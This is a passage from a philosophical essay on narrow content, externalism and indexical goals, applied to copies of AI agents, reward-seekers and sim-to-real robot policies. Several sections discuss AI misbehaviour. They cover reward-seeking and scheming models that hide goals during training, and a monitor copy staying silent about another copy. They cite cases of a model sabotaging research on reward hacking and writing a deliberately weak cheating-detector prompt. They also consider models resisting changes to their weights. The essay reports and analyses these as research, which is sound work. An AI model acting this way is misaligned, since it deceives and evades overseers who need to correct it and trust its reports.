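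By 1995 Fodor no longer thought psychology needed narrow content, because he had come to believe that the laws of nature rule out cases like Twin Earth. That reason does not apply to the two plants, because the laws of nature allow an alloy that produces misleading readings on two instruments.

### Classifying things by their surroundings

Burge accepts that the environment affects people only through their bodies. In 1986 he wrote that "causation is local" but argued that scientists may still classify what goes on inside a body partly by what is normally outside it. For example, a heart and a similar organ that pumps waste are different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other.

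Egan adds examples from other sciences. Geologists classify rocks as igneous or sedimentary by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism* (1993) likewise concludes that general claims about science and causation cannot show that psychology must classify duplicates together.

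Burge also claimed that psychologists already classify mental states by their relations to the environment. His main example was David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system works out three-dimensional shapes from flat images. An image alone does not contain enough information to determine the shapes, so the system relies on built-in assumptions that are usually true. For example, it assumes that a set of moving points belongs to a single rigid body whenever their motion allows it. With that assumption, three views of four points that don't all lie in one plane are enough to recover their arrangement in space. Burge argued that the theory identifies visual states by what normally causes them. In a world with different objects or optical laws, a physically identical visual system could therefore have states that represented something else.

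Egan doubts that Marr's theory classifies states by what they represent at all. The theory's most basic level of description specifies the mathematical function that the visual system computes, and duplicates compute the same function in any world.

An engineer could say that the sorting agent's state *S* arises when the numbers from the camera and probe fall in a certain range, which is true at both plants, or that *S* detects copper, which presupposes something about the agent's surroundings or training. The first description is enough to predict every movement of the arm, while the second helps explain why the developers trusted the agent and why the customer at Plant B is unhappy. Fodor's argument therefore shows that a narrow classification is useful, but not that it is the only legitimate one.

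An example from Brian Loar suggests that we often use narrow classifications without noticing. Someone finds a diary from either Earth or Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The finder can understand why the diarist stayed ashore without knowing which liquid was rough. Egan thinks such examples leave Burge's case unproven, and concludes that psychology doesn't have to ignore the environment but most likely will. A later paper, *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, gives a general argument for preferring narrow classifications.

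### One function with two values

Many defenders of narrow content accept that Oscar wants H2O and Twin Oscar wants XYZ, but think that the two men also share something that explains both facts. Stephen White and Fodor proposed that Oscar and Twin Oscar share a mathematical function that takes a context as input and gives wide content as output. For a goal, the output is a satisfaction condition.

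In the simplest version for the sorting agent, the context *c* is the plant where a copy runs:

*f*(*c*) = the bin is full of the kind of fitting that gives the right readings in *c*

*f*(Plant A) = the bin is full of copper fittings

*f*(Plant B) = the bin is full of alloy fittings

The copies have the same function but get different values from it, much as two people who say "here" follow the same rule but refer to different places. So whether the copies have the same goal depends on whether "goal" means the function or its value.

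This version assumes that a copy's present surroundings determine the kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, that gives the wrong result for a traveller who has just landed on Twin Earth, so the context has to include the place where the traveller acquired the thought. White therefore used two contexts, one for acquiring a thought and one for having it. With *a* for the training environment and *o* for the plant where the copy now runs, the function becomes:

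*g*(*a*, *o*) = the bin at *o* is full of the kind of fitting that gave the right readings in *a*

The two versions disagree about case 1, where both copies come from one training on copper:

| Copy | What determines the kind | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, case 1 | Training or present surroundings | Copper in the bin | Achieved |
| Plant B, case 1 | Training (*g*) | Copper in the bin | Not achieved |
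| Plant B, case 1 | Present surroundings (*f*) | Alloy in the bin | Achieved |
| Plant B, case 2 | Training or present surroundings | Alloy in the bin | Achieved |

The idea of a function does not settle the dispute between theories of training and theories of present surroundings, because each side can write its theory as a function and still disagree about the inputs. For example, someone who thinks the goal was only ever about sensor readings can write a function that ignores the metal. Strict duplicates share the same function, whichever one is right.

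It may seem odd to call a function a goal, since nothing counts as achieving it until someone supplies a context. Fodor admitted a similar problem for beliefs, because a function by itself is neither true nor false. An idea that Robert Stalnaker introduced for another purpose can address this problem. The idea is to ask, for each context, whether the goal the copy would have there is achieved there. Together, the answers give a single condition that all the copies share. Under *g*, the condition is that the metal in the bin is the metal from training. The copy at Plant A meets this condition and the copy at Plant B in case 1 does not, so copies with the same narrow goal can differ in whether they achieve it.

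### What has to stay the same

Ned Block and Stalnaker raise a more serious objection. The function is supposed to cover every context in which the agent could be in the same state, but nobody can say which contexts those are without knowing what makes it the same state, and that requires already knowing what the state means.

Suppose a network counts as being in state *S* whenever the same numbers are active in it. Software can be connected to almost anything, so a trader could feed the sorting agent's network two figures about a company's shares in place of colour and conductivity, and treat the command to grip as an order to buy. If the figures fell in the right range, the network would be in state *S*, and the function would have to return a goal about shares. The duplicates would then share something so general that it would hardly count as content. One could instead require the state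 to be about copper, but that relies on wide content again and excludes the alloy-trained agent in case 2. Requiring the state to have the same narrow content would be circular, because the function was meant to explain narrow content.

This objection is harder to answer for software than for people, since human brains normally come with the same kinds of eyes and hands. A defender can count the camera, the probe and the arm as parts of the agent. The trader's system is then not a duplicate, and the function covers only places where such a body handles objects. This rule is sensible for comparing the two plants, but it is a decision about where the agent ends, and nothing in the weights or activations requires it.

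Even with the body held fixed, it is hard to describe the shared goal in narrow terms, because words like "conductivity" and "fitting" may refer to different things in a strange enough world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree. "Fittings with this colour and conductivity" is narrower than "copper fittings" because it applies at both plants, and it may be narrow enough for an engineer comparing the copies.

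Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne give another argument against narrow content in a 2018 book. *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content"* gives the example of assigning "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought, which guarantees that duplicates match. A useful assignment must also get right which thoughts are true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Mirror Man has a symmetrical brain and thinks "Kit is human" in both halves at the same time. "Kit" refers to a person in the left half and a wax figure in the right, so only the left half's thought is true. But the two thoughts are internally alike and have the same thinker, so they must share a narrow content. Even if that content is a function from the world, the thinker and the time to a truth value, it gives the wrong answer for one of them.

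A controller with two identical halves, one for a copper belt and one for an alloy belt, would raise the same problem. One reply is that Mirror Man is two thinkers. This reply is easier to accept for the controller, because its halves could be two running copies. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne give other examples that the reply does not answer, but those examples matter less for two copies at separate plants.

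In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) recommend building simulated agents in simulated worlds, where researchers can see both the agents' internal states and what caused them. They would keep the particular concept in each agent's mind but stop asking whether two such concepts are of the same type. They say that accounts combining internal and external factors "don't ease the pain so much as describe it". A complete record of each copy's states, training and surroundings would prevent some confusion. But the manager of Plant B could not use it to determine whether the copy had failed at its goal, because the record would not include a rule for what counts as failure.

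### Reading goals off an AI system

The dispute matters in practice to people who want to work out an AI system's goals by examining its internals. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a long-term project called thought logging. A second system would use the facts about an AI's computation to produce a running list of the AI's goals, judgements and similar states. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

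He wants the log to list the concepts in use and also distinguish goals from beliefs. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Like his quasi-desires, these goals and beliefs don't require the system to have a mind.

Externalism is an obstacle because two systems with the same computation could need different logs. Chalmers gives three possible responses:

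- The logging system could take facts about the environment as further input. The difficulty is that researchers may not know in advance which facts it needs, and some may be unknown.
- The log could record only narrow content, which he thinks all mental states have. He suggests that this may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
- The log could use facts about the environment where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

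For the two plants, the first response requires deciding which environment matters. If the logging system uses the training records, it may write "copper" for both copies. If it uses each plant's stock list, it may write "copper" for one and "alloy" for the other, or "copper" for both if Plant B's list is wrong. The second response gives both copies the same entry, but the objection about what to hold constant makes it unclear what that entry should be. The third would produce something like "Goal: fill the bin with fittings around here that have this colour and conductivity", which an engineer could use immediately.

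Chalmers thinks that narrow descriptions usually lose little explanatory power. That is right for explaining the arm's movements. The loss is greater when someone wants to know what the world would be like if the system succeeded, because two very different outcomes can fit the same narrow description. That question is a large part of why people ask about a powerful system's goals.

### Values that depend on hidden variables

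The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a closely related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, starting with human values. People care about things they cannot observe, such as whether a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily. They care about whether the friend is actually happy, not just whether they believe it, so deceiving them would not give them what they want. Yet their values are defined in terms of their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that value.

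He makes this precise with an idealised agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*)]. *X* stands for the variables in the agent's model of the world, and *u* measures how much the agent values each state they could be in. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the agent can only infer them from its observations. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, the latent variables correspond to in the environment or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means here.

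The sorting agent from the earlier reward-learning example has no such model, only estimates of reward. Suppose a more sophisticated agent has one with a latent variable for the kind of metal in each fitting. It values fittings of type 1, and under its model a fitting with the right readings has a 99% chance of being type 1. Copies at the two plants each put 1,000 such fittings in their bins, and both expect a utility of 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The true utility at Plant A is 1,000 if type 1 corresponds to copper. At Plant B it is 0 if type 1 corresponds to copper and 1,000 if it corresponds to the alloy. If type 1 corresponds to nothing real, there may be no true utility at either plant.

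The copies have the same model, utility function and expectations, but nothing inside them determines which of these figures is right. This is the Twin Earth problem in mathematical form. A safety researcher who could read an agent's entire utility function from its weights might therefore still not know the agent's goals.

The problem would become practical if a second system tried to help both copies, such as a supply system that knows metallurgy and orders fittings for the two plants. If it used the copies' model, it couldn't tell the metals apart either. If it used its own, it would have to decide which metal to count as type 1. In a comment on the essay, Abram Demski argues that nobody should impose such a translation from outside, because how to handle it depends partly on the preferences of the agent being helped. He suggests that the helper should use the agent's prior beliefs as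 well as its values, though for people he means the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. The supply system would then get guidance from an agent only if that agent had preferences about what to do when its model proves too crude.

In Wentworth's model, internal state can also settle whether an agent values type-1 fittings or only the readings. An agent that values the readings expects a utility of 1,000 from its full bin and has nothing to gain from a better test of the metal. An agent that values type-1 fittings expects about ten of its fittings to be the wrong type, and it would give up to ten fittings' worth of utility for a perfect test that let it find and replace them. This difference comes from the agents' models and utility functions, so strict duplicates cannot differ in this way. Someone who found that the copies' utility function valued type-1 fittings could rule out the answer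 that they only ever wanted the readings, even without knowing which metal type 1 is.

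## Judging goals that refer to the agent itself

Suppose the developers install both copies of the sorting agent at Plant A instead of at different plants. The copies work side by side at one belt, each with its own bin. They have the same training, the same surroundings and the same copper, so any theory about which metal a goal concerns gives the same answer for both. Their goals still differ in one sense, because the left-hand copy succeeds when the left bin is full and the right-hand copy succeeds when the right bin is full.

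Philosophers call words such as "I", "my", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An indexical goal likewise depends on who has it, where and when. Copies that share the goal "I finish my task" each have a different task to finish, whereas "the left bin is full" concerns the same bin whoever wants it. Accepting this doesn't require externalism, since someone who thinks that strict duplicates share all their narrow content can still agree that two of them may say "my bin" and mean different bins.

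### The shopper and the trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter, and eventually he realised that he was the shopper. In the teaching handout *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, Sider points out that Perry's beliefs must have changed at that moment, because he stopped following the trail. Yet he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Even the belief that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him if he had forgotten his own name. Only the thought "I am making a mess" explains what he did, which is why Perry considers the indexical "I" essential.

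A copy of an AI system can be in the same position. If a copy reads in a maintenance log that agent 2 is dropping fittings, it has a reason to check its own gripper only if it believes it is agent 2.

David Kaplan, another American philosopher, distinguished an expression's character from its content. The character is the rule that determines what the expression refers to in each context, and the content is what that rule gives in a particular context. The character of "I" is roughly "whoever is speaking or thinking", so when Perry says "I", it contributes Perry to the content. Two thoughts can have the same content but different characters. In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner (2009) describes seeing himself in a mirror without realising it and thinking, "His collar is stained." That thought and "My collar is stained" concern the same collar, but only the second would make him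 reach for his own. Thoughts can also share a character but differ in content. People who think "I am on fire" tend to do much the same thing, although each is thinking about a different person. Kaplan therefore held that we use character to explain and predict what people do.

In these terms, the two copies at the belt have goals with the same character but different contents. White and Fodor defined narrow content using functions that work the same way.

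Cappelen and Dever argued in a 2013 book that indexicals are not special and that the whole topic is an illusion. One reason for doubt is that people often don't realise that two names refer to the same thing, and explaining this doesn't require an indexical. Lois Lane, for example, doesn't realise that Clark Kent is Superman. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally meant. The sceptics have a point about very simple machines. The sorting agent has no representation of itself, and its commands move its own arm only because engineers wired it that way, yet its goal still concerns its own bin. But an LLM agent that reads messages about several copies, including itself, needs some way to work out which one it is.

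### Two patients with one wish

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, drew a more radical conclusion from an imagined case of two gods who know every fact about which world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about their world, they must lack some other kind of knowledge. Lewis inferred that what we believe or want is a property we ascribe to ourselves or want to have. For example, someone who wants to be famous wants to have the property of being famous. Attitudes of this kind are called *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

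On Lewis's account, the two copies want exactly the same thing, to be an agent with a full bin, but one can succeed while the other fails. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, gives the example of two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in identical hospital wards. Each learns that he is either D or E, that D faces hours of painful surgery and that E will recover easily. Each hopes that he is not D. In a sense they have the same desire, but only E's is satisfied.

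The copies' goals differ in content in Kaplan's terms and are the same in Lewis's, but the choice of terms doesn't change what each copy will do or which outcomes would satisfy it. Someone comparing copies is safer asking whether an outcome could satisfy one copy's goal but not the other's. If each copy wants its own bin full, filling only one bin would do this.

Lewis also tried to treat ordinary desires as a special case of *de se* ones. On his view, wanting some dogs to have tails is wanting to live in a world where some dogs have tails. Nolan objects that many desires cover worlds in which the person who has them doesn't exist. Most people would prefer their parents to have been happy and childless than to have been murdered before having children, although they would not exist in either case. An agent that simply wants the bins full could likewise prefer that the plant had bought a better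 machine and never installed the agent. Nolan's objection makes little difference when both copies are already running, but it is a reason not to treat the goal "the bins are full" as really a wish about oneself.

### How far "water" is like "here"

Putnam's comparison of "water" with indexicals holds when people first introduce the word. "This is water", said beside a lake, picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, much as "here" picks out two different places. The comparison fails for later uses, as Burge showed with his example of the traveller. Burge also resisted it because, if "water" worked like "here", the two Oscars could share a single concept and merely apply it in different places. We could then learn nothing from Twin Earth about the content of their thoughts.

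The goal "my bin is full of copper" contains an expression of each kind. When operators move a copy from Plant A to Plant B, "my bin" immediately starts to refer to the bin at Plant B. If training history determines which metal the goal is about, that metal is still copper. This difference between the bin and the metal almost disappears if present surroundings always determine content, as Falvey and Owens hold, because the metal then changes as quickly as the bin.

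Training can leave the indexical part of a goal unsettled, just as it left the metal unsettled. If the agent trained with only one bin, "the bin in front of me is full" and "that particular bin is full" fitted every reward equally well. This ambiguity is easier to investigate than the one about copper, because the two bins are in different places and a copy that can tell them apart may behave differently.

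### One fitting and two bins

Suppose each bin at the shared belt has room for one more fitting, and only one fitting is left. Each copy can reach for it or hold back. If only one reaches, it gets the fitting. If both reach, their arms collide, and the fitting has a one in five chance of falling on the floor. If it doesn't fall, each copy is equally likely to get it. The table gives the expected value to a copy under two goals, counting a full bin as 1.

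| This copy | The other copy | If it wants its own bin full | If it wants as many full bins as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | Reaches | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reaches | Holds back | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Reaches | 0 | 1 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

A copy that wants its own bin full does better by reaching, whatever the other copy does. So both copies reach, and a fifth of such fittings end up on the floor. The copies compete even though they have the same weights, the same training and goals of the same character. Copies that want as many full bins as possible have no reason to compete, because they don't care which bin a fitting goes into.

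Copies that share a goal may still fail to get the fitting. If both receive the same inputs and follow the same fixed rule, they will both reach or both hold back. If each chooses at random, independently of the other, their best strategy is to reach five times in six, which puts the fitting in a bin about 83% of the time. The rule "the left-hand copy takes it" would work every time, but to follow it, each copy has to know whether it is the left-hand one. So even copies with a goal that isn't indexical may need indexical beliefs to achieve it.

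### Wanting reward on the current episode

Much of the AI safety discussion of indexical goals concerns reward. A model trained by reinforcement learning might come to want the reward itself, and researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. In the usual version, it wants high reward on the current training episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action. "The current episode" is indexical, so two copies of this reward-seeker want different rewards.

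An episode can be part of a conversation or span several. Some developers train a model to confess if it cheated on a task, and they reward the confession separately. The confession is then its own episode, even if it comes straight after the task. In other training, several conversations may share one reward and so form one episode.

Redwood Research describes a wider family of fitness-seekers, AIs that want to do well in the selection process that training amounts to. Some care about less than an episode. In basic reinforcement learning, the training strengthens an action taken at time *t* in proportion to its return:

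*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, and *γ* discounts later rewards, as it did in Q-learning. A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action. If *γ* is 0.9, it prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1.1 two steps later, which is worth 0.81 × 1.1, or about 0.89. Its successive actions can therefore work against each other, as though each belonged to a different agent. When a single reward arrives at the end and nothing is discounted, as is common for LLMs, every action has the same return, so the actions don't conflict.

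Other fitness-seekers care about what happens beyond a single episode. An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern of thinking that shapes the AI's behaviour after training, and would give up reward for that. Redwood Research distinguishes all fitness-seekers from schemers, which want influence only as a means to something else. One argument is that fitness-seeking may be more likely to arise because a schemer has to keep checking whether doing well in training still serves its further goal. If it always does during training, that extra reasoning is never useful and may fade away.

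The scope of a copy's goal affects how it treats other copies. Suppose developers use one copy to monitor another for misbehaviour. A monitor that wants reward on its own episode gains nothing by covering up for the other copy, and it may lose reward if the developers find out. Redwood Research therefore expects it to report what it sees, at least until the misbehaviour becomes too subtle for developers to recognise or the other copy persuades or manipulates the monitor. A monitor that seeks influence might stay silent because a report could lead the developers to withdraw the model that both copies run on.

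These are idealised types, and real models are probably mixtures. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking, and Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation where several of its authors work, reports that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases it. This increase does not show whose reward the model is seeking, because a model that wanted reward for every copy of itself would also do whatever it thought its grader rewarded.

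### Whether training makes goals indexical

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the usual reward-seeker with one that wants reward for a larger self, such as every copy with its weights. Its main argument for the narrower goal is that a model with the wider one loses reward whenever episodes affect each other. For example, if the model that confesses to cheating wants future copies to be able to use the same trick, it may keep quiet so that the developers don't fix the flaw. It then scores badly on the confession. Similarly, when several copies work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another loses time on its own part. Training would weaken the tendency to help in both cases.

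The pressure exists only if episodes interact, and the post acknowledges that in much current training they don't. A model may also be more likely to start with the wider goal, because the text it first learns from usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers then train it to have a consistent personality across conversations. A model that starts with the wider goal could also learn to hide it during training to keep it. Yet switching to the narrower goal might take only a small change to the weights, because both goals are about reward and differ only in what counts as "self".

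For reward-seekers in the near future, the post gives a 55% chance to the narrow goal, 25% to a wider goal that the model hides to protect, and 20% to a wider goal that it doesn't protect. These are one writer's tentative judgements, and are close to evenly split on whether copies would want reward for one another.

Alexander Meinke, an Apollo researcher, has disputed two arguments for expecting indexical goals. One is based on the characters that a model learns from text. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that a model must learn how different kinds of people think to predict what they write. One might expect a character drawn from that material to pursue things for itself. Meinke replies that the same reasoning could equally favour goals about something in the real world. As mild evidence, Meinke cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards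 tried to sabotage research on preventing this, so that future copies could get reward easily. The LessWrong post describes a similar case, in which a model wrote a deliberately weak prompt for a cheating detector that would never be applied to its own episode. The post treats this as limited evidence because researchers had built the model specifically to cheat.

The other argument is that training several agents together forces each to look after itself. Meinke finds this plausible but thinks that training on long tasks pushes the opposite way and is currently more common. A model working on a long task often sends parts of it to sub-agents, which are copies of itself. It may also have to summarise its work when its context fills up and continue from the summary. In both cases, it does better if it treats the other copies, or itself later in the task, as working toward the same goal.

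Under Redwood Research's definition, however, sub-agents that share a reward are all in one episode. This kind of training could produce a copy that is loyal to its team and indifferent to every other team with the same weights. "My team's task succeeds" is still an indexical goal. Evidence that a model helps its own sub-agents would fit either view, but sabotage on behalf of future copies is harder to explain by team loyalty, because those copies share no reward with the saboteur.

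### What a model takes itself to be

An indexical goal leads to different actions depending on what an agent takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* lists several candidates for an LLM, including one conversation (the instance), the weights, a character, the whole family of models and all the instances running at once. A model that identifies with its weights might resist changes to them, while one that identifies with its character might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. The paper also finds that changing a model's identity can shift its behaviour as much as changing its goal. This is consistent with identity affecting how a model acts on a goal, though how much the result shows depends on how different the goals were.

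Telling a model that it is all its instances need not change what its word "my" refers to. Nolan mentions Mad Jim, who falsely believes he is Napoleon but still refers to Mad Jim when he says "I". In practice, such a false belief can be hard to distinguish from a change in reference. If each copy at the belt wanted "my bins" full and believed it was both copies, the two would act like copies with a shared goal.

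*The Artificial Self* also tested which identities models accept. In one experiment, 15 models from six companies each received an identity in the system prompt. The researchers then told each model that they might replace this identity and asked it to rate seven options from −2 to +2. The options had neutral labels and appeared in random order. Not counting each model's rating of the identity it already had, the identity of being the weights averaged +0.59 and that of being a character averaged +0.58. A purely professional role averaged −0.02, a list of rules −0.96, and a self-contradictory version of the weights identity −1.72. A reworded version of the weights identity that kept its meaning averaged +0.58, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

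A second experiment with 13 models compared six coherent identities and a minimal prompt that said only that the model was an AI assistant. Starting from the minimal prompt, models preferred to switch to another identity 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 liked the character identity best. But when a prompt assigned one of the six identities, models on average rated it between 4.49 and 4.96 out of 5 and put it first in 75% to 96% of trials. Models told that they were a single instance rated that identity 4.95, and those told that they were a character rated theirs 4.96. The models only rated descriptions, and no trial let them gain or lose anything for another copy. The ratings suggest that a prompt can change how a model describes itself, so two copies with the same weights but different prompts may disagree about whether "my" refers to a single instance or something broader.

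A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, questions whether coherence makes an identity last. The original test included only one contradictory identity and showed it beside its coherent version, which may have made its flaws obvious. The follow-up used contradictory versions of all six identities, never showed the coherent and contradictory versions of an identity together, and ran 4,200 trials on five models. Every coherent identity still had a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when a contradictory identity was in the system prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

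Much of that result came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred their assigned identity every time. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions. It sometimes rejected the identity and sometimes explained the contradictions away, for example by treating them as a planted test and keeping the rest of the identity. It explained contradictions away only for the identity in its own prompt.

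## Applying the judgement to robots trained in simulators

As an example of case 3, suppose a controller learns in a simulator to push simulated blocks onto a mark. On its first day in a physical robot, it pushes a wooden block onto a mark on a real table. It has never dealt with a physical object before, so it is unclear whether its goal is about wooden blocks. Another copy with the same weights may still be running in the simulator, which raises the question of whether the two copies have the same goal.

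### How a policy gets from a simulator to a robot

Roboticists call such a controller a policy. It takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. The simulator is a program that stores the position, mass and friction of each object, works out what happens when the simulated robot moves, and draws what a camera would see. To deploy the policy, engineers connect it to a real camera and motors. They call doing this without further training zero-shot transfer.

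Simulators are popular because collecting experience in the physical world is slow and takes many robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that one project needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues used thousands of simulated robots at once to train a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground in about twenty minutes, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

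The difficulty is that no simulator matches reality. Real motors respond late, and real tables are more or less slippery than the program assumes. One remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers keep varying the simulator's physics and appearance so that reality looks like one more variation. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, give a formal definition. Let *ξ* stand for the simulator's settings, such as the lighting and the height of the table. The program draws new settings at random from a distribution *p*(*ξ*), so the observations *x* that the policy receives in training follow

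*p*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*x* | *ξ*) *p*(*ξ*) d*ξ*

This distribution is meant to ensure that every observation that can occur in reality can also occur in training. It doesn't have to equal the real distribution. For example, if the simulator draws friction values between 0.3 and 0.9 and the real table's friction is 0.5, the policy has already practised with similar friction.

According to He and Xu, the method dates to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained a vision system on synthetic images with random textures, lights and camera positions. It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI widened the ranges of randomisation as the policy improved, and transferred a policy for handling a Rubik's Cube to a real robot hand. But in 2018 Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomising the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot, and that they first had to model its motors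 better.

Other methods bring the simulator closer to reality, such as scanning a real room or adjusting the program until simulated movements match recorded ones. A policy can also adapt while it runs. Kumar and colleagues trained a policy that uses a robot's recent movements to estimate the conditions the robot is walking in. It does this within a fraction of a second, without any change to its weights.

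### Recent results

*MolmoB0T* (2026) is strong evidence that a policy can learn to handle varied objects without any real data. Until recently, most roboticists thought at least some was necessary. The paper used scripted planners to generate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with varied lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. It then tested the resulting policies on picking up and placing objects in four real settings, with 120 trials for each policy. The best-known policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials, compared with 39.2% for a rival trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. A second robot did worse at opening doors, succeeding in two of nine trials, partly because of hardware faults.

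Other results vary widely. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy succeeded 43.3% of the time after training on 100 simulated demonstrations and 46.7% after training on 100 real ones. When the developers moved the robot, the table or the objects, a policy trained on a larger simulated set succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the policy trained on real demonstrations. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of only 35%, with ten trials per task. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy succeeded in 21 of 24 preliminary trials, but the developers gave it a geometric description of each scene, so it had to do much less visual perception.

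A result in *SkillWeaver* (2026) bears more directly on goals. A policy trained only on simulations of the test scene succeeded 30.8% of the time on the real robot, but only 1.3% of the time after the researchers swapped the objects' positions. A second policy, which also had broad simulated experience, succeeded 62.5% of the time before the swap and 57.2% after it. Apparently the first policy had learned to reach for a place, while the second had learned to reach for an object. Moving the objects revealed this difference, but no such rearrangement would show whether the second policy aimed to reach real objects or simulated ones.

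Most of these policies are not pure examples of case 3, because their developers started from models that had already learned from photographs, text or other robots. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer example. The robot, a single finger with three joints, had to reach for or push a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. A network trained on simulated images compressed each picture into ten numbers, and the policies learned from those numbers, also in simulation. Some of the policies then worked on the real robot without randomisation or further training.

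### Four answers about a wooden block

Roboticists rarely ask what such a policy is after, so the case for any answer has to come from applying philosophers' theories to their machines. At least four answers are available:

- The policy is after virtual blocks, and the wooden block is a lookalike.
- It is after whatever plays the part of a block, whether in a simulator or on a table.
- It is after real blocks, because those are what its designers had in mind.
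- There is no determinate kind of thing that it is after.

The first answer follows most directly from teleosemantics, the theory that a state is about what training selected it to bring about. The simulator calculated each reward from the position of a virtual block, and no wooden block ever affected a reward.

This answer holds only if virtual blocks are real objects. Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, and that perceiving them need not be an illusion. He writes mainly about virtual reality for people, but Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, examines his view by comparing virtual reality with scientific computer simulations. A robot simulator resembles both, since it represents physical processes and also has something like an inhabitant. If Chalmers is right, a policy that pushes a virtual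 block onto a virtual mark has really achieved something. If virtual objects are fictions, as his opponents hold, the policy's goal is more like a wish about something that doesn't exist. Champagne (2024) also rejects the claim that the virtual is real and insists that many people care about the difference.

If the goal is about virtual blocks, the copy in the simulator keeps achieving it, but the copy on the robot never does, even when it puts a real block exactly where everyone wanted it. Engineers' success rates measure whether the robot does what the engineers want, not whether the policy achieves its own goal.

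It is harder to say which digital object the goal concerns. *PROC4GEM* (Lin, Humplik and colleagues, 2025) used one program, MuJoCo, to calculate how objects move and another, Unity, to draw them. In such a system, the camera images depend on data in Unity, while success depends on positions calculated by MuJoCo. Chalmers, who pays particular attention to data structures in *The Virtual as the Digital*, could say that the virtual object includes both sets of data. But the policy trained on a great many virtual objects, each existing for one short episode. Something has to unite them into a kind, and the most obvious candidate is how they behave. If behaviour defines the kind, it is hard to exclude a wooden block that behaves in the same way.

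### A brain that leaves its vat

Putnam's 1981 argument about brains in vats seems to count against the answer that the policy pursues real blocks. He imagined brains that have always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all their experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* introduces his reasoning with a Martian, whose planet has no trees. The Martian sees a blob of paint that happens to look like a tree and forms a mental image exactly like a human's image of one. Putnam's intuition is that the Martian's image does not represent a tree, because nothing connects it to trees. By the same reasoning, the brains' word "tree" does not refer to trees. He concluded that if such a brain thought "I am a brain in a vat", it would be wrong, because its word "vat" would not refer to the real vat around it.

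Until it is deployed, a policy trained in a simulator is in much the same position as the brains. Connecting it to a robot is like giving one of them a body. If content doesn't change immediately after a move, the policy's block state is not about wooden blocks at first, just as a newly arrived Earth traveller's word "water" is not about XYZ. If the policy has frozen weights and no memory, its block state may never come to be about wooden blocks.

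Putnam, however, stipulated that the vat and its computer came about by chance, without a designer. Robot simulators have designers who know what blocks are and often take measurements from real things. If a virtual block's mass and friction come from a wooden block, the wooden block played a part in producing the virtual one. The virtual block is therefore more like Stampe's photograph of Judy than like something that resembles a wooden block by accident.

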